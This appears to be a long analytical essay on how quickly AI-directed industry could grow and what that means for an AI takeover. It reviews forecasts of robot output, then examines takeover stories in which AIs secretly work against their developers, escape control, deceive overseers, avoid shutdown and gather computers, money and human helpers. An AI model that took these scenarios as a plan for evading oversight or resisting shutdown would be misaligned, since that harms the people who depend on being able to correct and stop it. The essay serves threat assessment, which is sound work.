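| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Output doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
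| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3½ years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2¾ years |

Doubling humanoid output every six months is easier while output is small. Most buyers want today's humanoids for research or marketing, since the machines can't yet do much useful work. Denain and Rivière therefore don't trust the trend, which would give about 75 million humanoids a year by 2031.

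The first robot part to run short would probably be the reducer, a precision gearbox that turns a motor's high speed into the force to lift a limb. Each joint needs one. The world makes about 3 million of one essential type a year, and a humanoid uses six, so current supply is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, and only if no other industry gets any. Robots with dexterous hands would need far more reducers. Suppliers can expand, since making reducers doesn't require clean rooms or the precision of chip-making.

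Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if humanoids suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 and might be making 5 to 10 million, but that more than 15 million would need unusual luck. Ten million a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. These estimates are for an industry run by ordinary people, and they mostly leave out robots that help build more robots.

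### The industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion* that once AI can direct physical work as well as people do, factories could make robots that build more factories, and output would keep compounding. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the paper. They expect this growth to start later than an intelligence explosion and to run more slowly. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies almost at once, but one that has designed a perfect humanoid robot would need years to make millions. They divide the process into three stages.

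| Stage | What happens | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | AI watches workers through phones and sensors, and gives each one instructions | A single rise in output of about 10 times |
| Fully autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines do all the work, including making more machines | Doubles in about a year at first, then faster |
| Nanotechnology | Machines close to the scale of atoms build almost any structure | Doubles in days or weeks |

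Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough and say they are less confident in it than in their other work. Its most important figure is one year, which they reach in two ways.

The method Davidson and Hadshar trust more compares what factories produce with what factories are worth. In 2022, US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using buildings and equipment worth $5.4 trillion. (The note gives these figures in billions, an obvious slip that doesn't affect the ratio.) If all that output were new buildings and equipment, factories would produce as much again in about two years. If each new machine went to work as soon as it was finished, the stock would double in about 70% of that time. They don't make that correction, but they think superhumanly good management could make factories two to four times as productive, which brings the estimate down to a year or less. They also count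 human labour as roughly half the cost of making equipment, and assume that automated factories running day and night would more than make up for it.

Davidson and Hadshar's other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock works three times as many hours, and they assume that good AI control makes each hour twice as productive, so the robot's work is worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

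But the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots has to double in one year, their makers must pay for the new factories within that year, and this part of the cost rises tenfold. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about one because AI would replace the expensive human planning. These corrections are large and partly cancel, so the agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems.

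### Ten doublings

Ten doublings multiply a stock by about 1,000 (2^10 is 1,024). Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had been built as of 2025, so ten doublings would bring the stock to about 100 million. That would take ten years if the stock doubled every year, or two and a half years if it doubled every three months.

The pace would probably increase. Products tend to get cheaper to make as manufacturers produce more of them, and if a robot takes half the resources to make, robots can multiply twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar guess from the history of other industries that the stock of robots would double between one and five times before the doubling time halved. Their figure for the economy as a whole is three doublings.

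| Doubling time | Time for a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|
| One year throughout | 10 years |
| Three months throughout | 2½ years |
| Starts at one year, halves after every 5 doublings | 7½ years |
| Starts at one year, halves after every 3 doublings | 5.4 years |
| Starts at one year, halves after every doubling | 2 years |

The guess about learning matters a lot, but it can't hold forever. If the doubling time kept halving after every three doublings, infinitely many doublings would fit into six years.

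Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate a limit on how fast robot industry could grow. A fruit fly population can double in about a day under ideal conditions, and a rat population in about six weeks. They conclude that robot industry might eventually double in days or weeks. A reader of the online version, *The industrial explosion*, objected that nothing pushed evolution toward the fastest possible design, so machines might be quicker still. The comparison could also overstate how fast industry can grow, because laboratory flies multiply on food that someone else has prepared, while an industry has to mine its ore and make its power as it grows.

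Davidson and Hadshar also check how far learning could go before the Earth ran out of room. They suppose that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth powers humanoids that use 100 watts each, like a human body. That would support 100 trillion robots, a billion times as many as people had built. By that point, the doubling time falls to a few days with slow learning, a few hours with middling learning, and less than a second with the fastest learning. The last result shows that such a long extrapolation is unreliable.

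### Starting from the economy that exists

Binder estimates the same pace from much more detailed data in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026). He uses the US government's tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, such as how much steel goes into machinery, and records of the equipment each industry owns. From these he calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow in step if robots and computers replaced every worker and all output went into expansion. With no new technology, such an economy would double about once a year. If half the output went to consumers, it would double every 20 months (Binder, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026).

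But no country has an economy of that kind. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* (Binder, 2026) starts from the present US economy, which makes too few machines and too little metal for rapid growth, and holds people's consumption at today's level. Machinery output could double within months, because it starts small. Energy would be the slowest important industry to grow, because it is already large and power plants need a lot of equipment. Its output would take at least two years after full automation to double, and Binder expects about four. The next doubling would take only about half as long. Breaking up unneeded buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most, partly because so much of the existing stock is housing.

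A simpler calculation in the same post is more relevant to a misaligned AI that starts with little. Binder imagines a separate, fully automated industry that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a fixed share of national income each year. With 13%, roughly what the US now puts into physical investment, the new industry matches the whole existing economy in about five years. With 0.1%, about $30 billion a year for the US, it takes about twelve years. Cutting the outside funding by a factor of 130 adds only seven years because most of the growth comes from compounding. An AI with modest resources could in principle catch up, but the industry around it would be far larger for a long time first.

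### How building time limits better machines

Binder also shows why the delays in the table of building times matter more as machines improve. Suppose that a set of machines can make new machines worth r times their own value each year, and that each new machine starts work only after a delay L. The machines that start work today were begun L years ago, when the stock was smaller. If the stock grows at a steady rate g, then

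g = r × e^(−gL)

and the doubling time is 0.69/g. With no delay, g equals r, and machines that are ten times as productive multiply ten times as fast. With a delay they don't.

| Yearly output of new machines, compared with the stock | No delay | 3-month delay | 1-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the stock | 8 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| 10 times the stock | 25 days | 2 months | 5 months |
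| 100 times the stock | 2½ days | 4 weeks | 2½ months |

With a one-year delay, the stock of machines doubles only about six times as fast when each machine is a hundred times as productive. The delay limits growth much as the waiting time W limits a single project, except that here further increases in productivity always bring some gain.

The effective delay is shorter than the construction time because a builder doesn't tie up all the materials on the first day. A factory that takes six months to complete delays the average piece of equipment by about three. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish most structures in three to six months. He assumes permits take no time, which seems too optimistic for a company that obeys the law but might be reasonable for an AI that doesn't. Chemical processes set a minimum time that better organisation can't shorten. For instance,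 he allows two weeks for precast concrete to harden.

### Gains from planning and gains from new machines

A fast AI could improve the planning of existing factories almost at once where people let it, but improvements that need new equipment have to wait until it is built. Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold gain from AI-directed labour comes almost entirely from better planning. They get it by multiplying three guesses: workers become twice as productive, firms become three times as productive, and twice as many people do manual work because AI has taken over the office jobs. The summary of their post on a mirror site, also titled *The industrial explosion*, estimates that all this would take a few years.

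That seems optimistic. One reader doubted that the manual workforce could double, since manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide. The gain also depends on equipment and materials keeping up, since even perfect instructions don't get more steel out of a furnace that is already full.

Binder's third post gives a smaller estimate of the gain from better management. In a typical manufacturing industry, the top tenth of plants produce at least roughly 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of that gap comes from things an AI could readily supply, such as good management and better use of software. The rest reflects factors like location, prices and errors in the data. Davidson and Hadshar's threefold gain compares average firms with top performers much rarer than one in ten, and doesn't account for how much of the difference a manager could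 copy.

Running existing equipment around the clock would help much more. In Binder's model, it cuts the time for energy output to first double from 4.3 years to 2.4, not counting construction delays. This takes workers or robots for the extra shifts, but no new factories.

Other gains arrive only as new plants replace or add to the old ones:

- Factories without people need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Leaving these out shortens Binder's doubling time from about 12 months to 9½.
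- A fast-growing economy would do better with cheap machines that wear out quickly, because a 30-year machine does most of its work after the economy has outgrown it.
- Older production methods used more workers and less machinery. If robot labour is cheap, a steel mill on the 1947 pattern could be a better investment than a modern one.

Together with better management, these changes would bring the doubling time to between four and eight months, using only technology that people have already used. Binder is confident about the offices and much less confident about the rest. A reader suggested making everything five times smaller, since many small machines complete their cycles faster, and calculated a doubling time of about five weeks. Nobody has built such an economy, and the tiny factories would eventually have to make full-sized goods.

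The Second World War shows how much human planners sped up production through organisation and urgency. Denain and Rivière report that US fighter output grew 1.25-fold a year before mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year after it, largely because car makers converted their factories. The synthetic rubber industry had hardly any factories to convert and took four years to build up, even with government funding.

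### Ores, suppliers and energy

Some readers of Davidson and Hadshar's note objected that robots need raw materials to build factories, so the price of ore and energy would soar as the robots multiplied. Davidson and Hadshar reply that shortages of raw materials have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or improved mining. They add that the human body is a capable machine made mostly of carbon, oxygen and other common elements. The body shows that such machines are possible but not how to build them, so this argument is more useful for the distant future than for the first few doublings.

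Binder replies that mining makes up only about 1% of US output, so growth would hardly slow even if copper and nickel took two or three times as much equipment to extract. Oil is the exception, because an economy a few times larger would use up the cheap reserves. Switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. One reader calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces, though manufacturers would presumably use much less of both. These arguments address cost but not time. Opening a new mine commonly takes more than a decade from discovery to production, much of it spent on exploration, finance and permits.

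Specialised suppliers may be a greater obstacle at the start. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. A commenter on Binder's first post suspected that advanced chips would hold back everything else by the fourth doubling, if not the first. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that a larger industry can make up for long lead times. He conceded that the problem might be hidden in his data within a broader sector. Someone else suggested that older types of chip would be much easier to scale up. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any equipment that is slow to get cheaper could hold back the rest.

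The economists Jones and Tonetti generalize this worry in a model of automation where every task is essential, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. Binder answers that workers freed from automated tasks can move to the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This works only if the workers can learn the remaining task and have the equipment for it, and former accountants, for example, wouldn't speed up the production of ASML's machines.

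Energy also limits how fast factories can multiply. A solar-powered factory has to collect enough energy to make the panels for its successor, and one reader argued that this takes about a year with current panels. If half of a factory's energy went into making panels, the panels would double in roughly 17 months, and doubling them faster would require a better energy source. Another reader pointed out that a year isn't a physical limit, since duckweed, a floating plant that also runs on sunlight, doubles in a few days. Davidson and Hadshar answered that sunlight could support trillions of robots, which leaves room to grow but doesn't establish how quickly the panels could be built.

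Another objection is that there wouldn't be enough buyers for all the output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that if owners spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. This might restrain companies, but it would restrain an AI that wanted factories for its own purposes only while it still had to earn money from customers.

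None of these calculations shows that governments and investors would allow such growth. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about his series. A forum user who reposted the interview thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is.

### What a faster build-up would mean for a takeover

Davidson and Hadshar claim that, other things being equal, a faster industrial explosion would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because "many routes to AI takeover go via AI controlling new physical infrastructure", though they don't list the routes. The claim seems right for any plan that needs an army of robots or its own power supply, but it matters less for an AI that could take over machines people had already built. An AI that needed new factories might not have to hide them, because governments and companies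 would have strong reasons of their own to build them and might put the AI in charge.

The doubling time determines how much a slow response matters. Suppose people notice something wrong and take a year to agree on what to do. If the number of machines doubles once a year, they will face twice as many as when they noticed, and if it doubles every three months, 16 times as many. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from January 2026, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings, at which a four-week delay would allow the same 16-fold increase. During the first years, when robots are few and the power plants are still under construction, the same delay would matter much less.

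## Does a fast digital gain last until the slow physical work is done?

A misaligned AI that needs its own factories has to hold on to its early gains until those factories are running, which takes years if industry doubles about once a year. Most published stories of an AI takeover combine a fast digital step with slow physical work, so they show how their writers expect an AI to get through the wait. Two stories from 2025 are detailed enough to analyze: the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, and the story of an AI named Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both are fiction by people who fear such a takeover, so they can't show how likely one is.

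### Thirty-three months in AI 2027

In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent, and each builds a series of ever more capable AI systems.

| When | What happens | What the step mostly waits for |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Agent-4, thinking about 50 times faster than people, secretly works against OpenBrain | Thinking, and chips for experiments |
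| October 2027 | A warning leaks to the press, and a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | People |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 finishes a successor, Agent-5, which it has designed to protect Agent-4 | Thinking, and chips for experiments |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 becomes an adviser to politicians and military leaders | People, who must come to trust it |
| First half of 2028 | Agent-5 gains almost complete control of OpenBrain's computers, and the public starts using it | People |
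| Rest of 2028 | Workers and robots build factories in special economic zones, which make a million robots a month by December | People and matter |
| 2029 | The US and China replace their AIs with a joint one, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the aims of both old AIs | People |
| Early 2030 | Robots and factories fill the zones and large parts of the ocean | Matter |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons | Hours, after years of preparation |

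About 30 of the 33 months are spent waiting for people to trust the AI or for machines to exist. In the notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors suppose that copies of Agent-5 think 200 times faster than people on average, so a century passes for them in the first half of 2028. Filling the zones with robots still takes about another year and a half.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but it deliberately waits because people could probably still switch it off. According to the scenario's notes, it cares much more about reliability than speed. It would lose very little by starting to colonise space a few years later, whereas a failed coup might let people stop it for good, since they still have nuclear weapons and more physical power. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, another co-author similarly writes that a misaligned AI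 could move against people as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a shorter story with few dates and don't present its details as a forecast. In it, a company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable uses some of that time to plan how to escape Galvanic's control.

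| Step | What it mostly waits for |
|---|---|
| Sable makes its plan during the 16-hour run | Thinking |
| Galvanic's customers start using Sable, and a copy gets outside the company's control | People, then computers |
| Sable gets money and rents computers | Computers and people |
| It recruits people to do physical work, including laboratory work | People |
| A virus that it had people make spreads and causes cancers | Matter |
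| People turn to AI for treatments, and robots replace lost workers | People and matter |
| Sable makes itself far more intelligent and builds molecular machines | Thinking, then matter |

Sable hides for much of the story, while Agent-5 works openly as an adviser that nearly everyone likes. Both need people to do most of the physical work until robots can take over.

### The stories at human speed

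Suppose that each AI has the same knowledge, skill and number of copies, but that each copy thinks no faster than a person.

If the AIs thought fifty times more slowly, the scenario in *AI 2027* would run into trouble in its first three months. Agent-4 takes about two months to design Agent-5, and this would take more than eight years if research slowed by the same factor. The delay would be shorter than that, because a shortage of chips for experiments already limits the research and hundreds of thousands of copies could still share the work. But DeepCent is only two months behind, so even a modest delay could make OpenBrain lose its lead, which is the committee's main reason for carrying on.

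If Agent-4 ran at human speed, its supervisors would be only a little better off. OpenBrain has about ten researchers who specialise in making such systems safe, and Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies, so each researcher would still have about 30,000 copies to supervise. They also have weaker AIs to help with the checking, but they can't fully trust those either.

Speed doesn't explain why the committee keeps using Agent-4, because its members have seen the evidence and have time to vote. If two of the six supporters changed their minds, the vote would go the other way. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also think the advances they describe for 2027 could plausibly come up to five times slower or faster.

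From 2028 onwards, thinking speed matters much less. Officials listen and read at their own pace, and builders wait for concrete and parts however quickly the instructions arrive. A slower Agent-5 would design worse robots and take longer to do it. The factories might also fall behind schedule. Denain and Rivière's more optimistic estimate was 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, while the scenario has factories making 12 million robots of various kinds a year two years earlier. If production took until 2031 to reach that rate, the story could end the same way in 2033, since by then nobody with power is trying to stop the AI.

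Sable's story depends more on speed at the start. In 16 hours, its 200,000 chips do as much work as one chip would do in 365 years, but they work in parallel. If the planning couldn't be divided among them, and Sable thought only as fast as a person, it would have 16 hours to plan before the run ended. At 50 times human speed, it would have the equivalent of 33 days. If the planning could be divided, the number of chips might make up for the lack of speed. Later, Sable has to stay ahead of investigators in a world that hasn't agreed to trust it, and thinking quickly could help it each time it is nearly caught.

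### Delay matters only if someone responds

A plan that involves K of thinking and W of waiting succeeds if K/s + W is less than the response time R, where s is the thinking speed. In *AI 2027*, W is about 30 months. If people had decided in January 2028 to shut Agent-5 down, the AI would have lost at any thinking speed, even if the shutdown had taken a year. It wins because people never start to respond, which makes R effectively infinite, so a slow thinker would win too.

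Between these extremes, an AI may face some risk of discovery every month. The table gives the AI's chance of finishing a hypothetical plan before anyone stops it, if the plan takes 24 months of thinking at human speed and 30 months of waiting.

| Risk of being stopped in any month | Thinking at human speed (54 months) | Instant thinking (30 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 97% |
| 2% | 34% | 55% |
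| 5% | 6% | 21% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 4% |

Speed adds most to the AI's chances when the risk is moderate. If the risk is tiny, even a slow AI almost always succeeds. If the risk is 10% a month, an AI that thinks instantly still almost always fails.

Digital intrusions don't usually stay secret for close to 30 months. The security firm Mandiant found that half of the intrusions it investigated in 2024 had gone unnoticed for 11 days or less. But that figure leaves out intrusions that nobody has found, and it includes intrusions by criminals who announced themselves by demanding a ransom. The SolarWinds intrusion, discovered in 2020, lasted unusually long. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence had access to government and company networks for about nine months before a security firm discovered them, but that is still a short time for building an industry.

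The monthly risk also changes. It rises when a hidden AI has to do something visible, such as buying equipment or paying workers, and may fall for an AI that people welcome. In *AI 2027*, people trust Consensus-1 more with every week that passes without treachery, and officials dismiss the few who still warn about it. A fast AI may also lower the risk by answering each suspicion at once. Agent-5 produces reassuring evidence for the committee overseeing it "with superhuman speed and polish". But the committee had already decided that things were probably fine, and a slower AI could have prepared much of this evidence in advance.

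The notes to *AI 2027* apply similar reasoning to escape. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think a misaligned AI would more likely stay in its data centre than break out, as AIs often do in earlier takeover stories. They expect people to eventually notice an escape, while an AI that stays gets computers and electricity from its owner and becomes more trusted. They add that they could be wrong, partly because copies outside could act quickly without asking anyone's permission.

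### What the AI has to keep

While it waits, a misaligned AI needs computers, electricity, money and willing people, and other people can cut off each of these.

| Need | What it is for | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Running the AI's copies | Data-centre owners, cloud companies, suppliers of spare parts |
| Electricity | Running and cooling the computers | Grid operators, fuel suppliers |
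| Money | Paying for everything else | Banks, exchanges, courts |
| Willing people | Repairs, building, transport, signing contracts | Any of them, by refusing or reporting it |

Renting 10,000 advanced chips at $2.50 an hour each, about what cloud companies charged for Nvidia's H100 in 2025, costs about $220 million a year. A theft as large as the one from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit would cover nearly seven years of rent. The chips and their servers would use about 14 megawatts, as much as 11,000 American homes, which is enough for the power supplier to notice. A company that learned it was renting chips to a misaligned AI could end the contract the same day.

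Computers also break. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and traced more than half of them to faulty chips or their memory. Restarting the software resolves some of these, but others need a technician to replace a part. An AI without human helpers would gradually lose its computers unless it had robots to repair them and factories to make the parts.

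In *AI 2027*, the AI depends on people long after it has become far more intelligent than they are. High salaries draw workers to the special zones, where Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. According to the notes, the robot economy at first relies heavily on goods from the human economy and gets its materials from human mines. During this period, a strike or an embargo would hurt the AI far more than it could in 2030.

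### Hiring people

Some readers of Critch's post about the slow-motion film suggested that an AI without a body could hire people. Companies routinely hire strangers over the internet, and Agent-5 does much the same with its building workers.

But those workers would still work at human speed. Suppose a technician spends seven hours a day working with her hands and one hour waiting for instructions. Instant instructions would save her that hour and make her about 1.14 times as fast. Better instructions might help much more, by preventing mistakes and wasted trips, but this gain comes from knowledge and planning. Hiring more people would save time only on tasks that can be done in parallel.

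More people also make it harder to keep a secret. If each helper has a 0.1% chance in any month of reporting something that exposes the AI, the chance of at least one such report is about 1% a month with ten helpers and 63% with a thousand. Many reports would come to nothing, because the helpers might not know who employed them and the police might not believe them. Still, an AI can't easily keep a large workforce for years unless people welcome it, in which case its workers have nothing to report.

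People who help a misaligned AI needn't share its aims. In *AI 2027*, American defence officials worry less about what a rogue AI could do alone than about its finding protection from a foreign government. The scenario's notes compare this to the Spanish conquistador Hernán Cortés. After fleeing the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, he allied with Tlaxcala and other cities that had their own quarrel with the Aztecs, then returned with mostly native armies and destroyed the city. A government that sheltered an AI to gain an advantage over its rivals might give it computers, power and workers for as long as the arrangement seemed useful.

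### Buterin's reply

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a reply to *AI 2027* in July 2025, which Kokotajlo reposted with his own comments (Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*). Buterin mostly sets aside how soon superhuman AI will arrive and whether it would be dangerous by default. He objects that in the scenario the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same. He argues that people should have much better defences too, since the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029.

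Most of his examples are about the final attack. He estimates that air filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light could reduce the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four. Sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected could reduce it by a factor of three, and a general boost to the immune system by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He thinks this would be enough to stop even measles.

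Buterin's estimate would stop measles only near the top of his range. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others. Cutting transmission 18-fold brings that to one or fewer, and the outbreak dies out, but a tenfold cut leaves it at 1.2 to 1.8, and the outbreak keeps growing, though far more slowly. The estimate also depends on most buildings having the equipment. Buterin answers that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and lamps in buildings.

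In computer security, he expects defenders to gain the advantage eventually, because developers can use AI to find a program's flaws before they release it. He argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies thinking 2,400 times faster than people can't produce secure code, superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario supposes. To help people, especially officials, resist persuasion, he would give them AI assistants that are loyal to them and can point out manipulation.

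Buterin thinks a substantial risk of partial failure would deter an AI that was already powerful and had a lot to lose, though he doesn't claim that people would win cleanly. Such deterrence seems plausible for Agent-5, which puts reliability first, but it might only make the AI wait longer. He says his defences work only if the leading AI does not control every police force and army, cannot break into every country's defences at once, and has not persuaded people that defences are unnecessary. He concedes that his argument is stronger if AI develops more slowly than in the scenario.

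Kokotajlo agrees with that last point and that relying on a single dominant AI is dangerous. He also suspects a real conflict would be messier than the scenario's sudden end. But in his story nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there is no trustworthy second-strongest AI to build the defences. He expects the leading companies to buy or crush their rivals during 2028. The AI researcher Abram Demski adds that misaligned AIs asked to design the defences could do the work badly. Yudkowsky doubts that defences would appear in time even without sabotage, pointing to how little governments did after Covid to prevent the next pandemic.

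Kokotajlo fears that trustworthy AIs six months behind a misaligned one would lose. Davidson replies that a takeover that needs years of building leaves them enough time to catch up. The slow physical work then helps the defenders, provided that trustworthy AIs exist. Davidson also doubts that sabotage would stay hidden. He says OpenBrain's staff could ask human experts for their 50 best ideas for defence and compare them with the AI's list, and a glaring omission would be suspicious. Kokotajlo thinks people would argue about what the omission meant and never agree to act.

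They also discuss whether several misaligned AIs would unite against people. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thinks the AIs could, and that people might be unable to tell which AI to trust. Davidson points out that only one AI needs to inform on the others, and that people can make more credible offers because they have courts and contracts. Finnveden doubts that people would offer enough.

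Kokotajlo's strongest objection is that defences against a sudden attack don't win a war. Even with secure power stations and clean air, France would still face an army of robots from the two largest economies. This objection would probably be decisive by 2030, but not in early 2028, when the army doesn't exist yet. Buterin's defences would therefore help most if people built them during the AI's long wait, but in *AI 2027* people see no need for them then.

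### How long would a response take?

There is no established figure for how long it would take people to regain control of a misaligned AI, and it isn't clear when to start counting. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND, 2025) reports that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments and companies also disagree about which warning signs matter. According to the report, containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds that very little work covers what to do once an AI is operating outside human control, and proposes a framework for containing it and making institutions and infrastructure more resilient.

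Other emergencies give a rough idea of how long each part takes. Understanding a problem can take weeks after someone notices it. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion nearly eight weeks after its first warning about them. Agreeing that there is an emergency also takes time. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency 30 days after China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019. Removal can take much longer. Security researchers found the Conficker worm in November 2008 and formed a joint group to fight it within three months, but three years later Microsoft still detected it on about 1.7 million computers.

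Conficker is a pessimistic comparison, because it was small enough to run unnoticed on an ordinary office computer. A leading AI model needs expensive chips, and far fewer places have enough of them. But Conficker couldn't reason about how to survive. If people took two months to notice the AI, a month to agree on a response and six months to switch off most of its computers, the response would take nine months. An AI that had to wait 30 months would lose, unless its remaining copies could rebuild faster than people removed them.

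RAND also ran an exercise in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). It was run four times. The exercise started with a visible attack, so it left out the weeks in which nobody is sure that anything is wrong, which may be the longest part of a real response.

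A paper by Vermeer, also at RAND, explores three technical options that the United States could in theory use alone, at short notice and worldwide: an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools. "Short notice" here doesn't include the time needed to decide whether to act. A pulse or a shutdown would also cut off payments, hospitals and emergency services, so leaders would want strong proof that the threat was real. An AI that gave them reasons to doubt the threat could gain weeks without acting quickly.

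### Three cases

Whether speed matters depends on how the AI's waiting time compares with the response, and on whether the early gain survives.

| Case | What has to be true | Example | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed is enough | The action needs a lot of thinking on the spot and very little waiting, it finishes before anyone can respond, and nobody can undo the result | An improvised intrusion that ends in publishing a secret | Prepared automatic defences, or a delay that the AI can't avoid |
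| Speed gives a head start | The AI gains something quickly, people are likely to notice, and the AI can keep its computers, power, money and helpers until the physical work is done | Sable after its escape | A response that cuts off one of those needs before robots can replace people |
| Speed is irrelevant | Nobody is responding, so a slow AI has time too, or the waiting is so long that people will respond first whatever the AI does | *AI 2027* from 2028, or a hidden factory that inspectors will find before it opens | If nobody is responding: someone starting to. If people respond first: the plan has already failed |

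Thinking speed adds nothing to the first case if the AI could plan everything beforehand. An AI that aims only to cause lasting damage may also fit the first case, because it doesn't need to keep anything afterwards. An AI that wants to rule, or just to keep existing without people, needs something to sustain it, so it fits one of the other two cases.

The second case is the hardest to judge, because the AI and people can each change the other's timetable. Speed helps the AI more here if it uses its lead to shorten the wait, for instance by taking over robots that people have already built, than if it only finishes its plans early and waits for deliveries. People can lengthen the wait by keeping spare parts, fuel and repair work under the control of different groups, so that the AI would need all of them to cooperate.

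An AI can also move from one case to another. Agent-5 had no need to hurry in 2028 because the officials who could stop it wanted its help. If they had ordered its replacement that autumn, it would have had to defend its computers at once. At that point the factories were still being built, the materials came from human mines, and the people building the robots could have stopped work.
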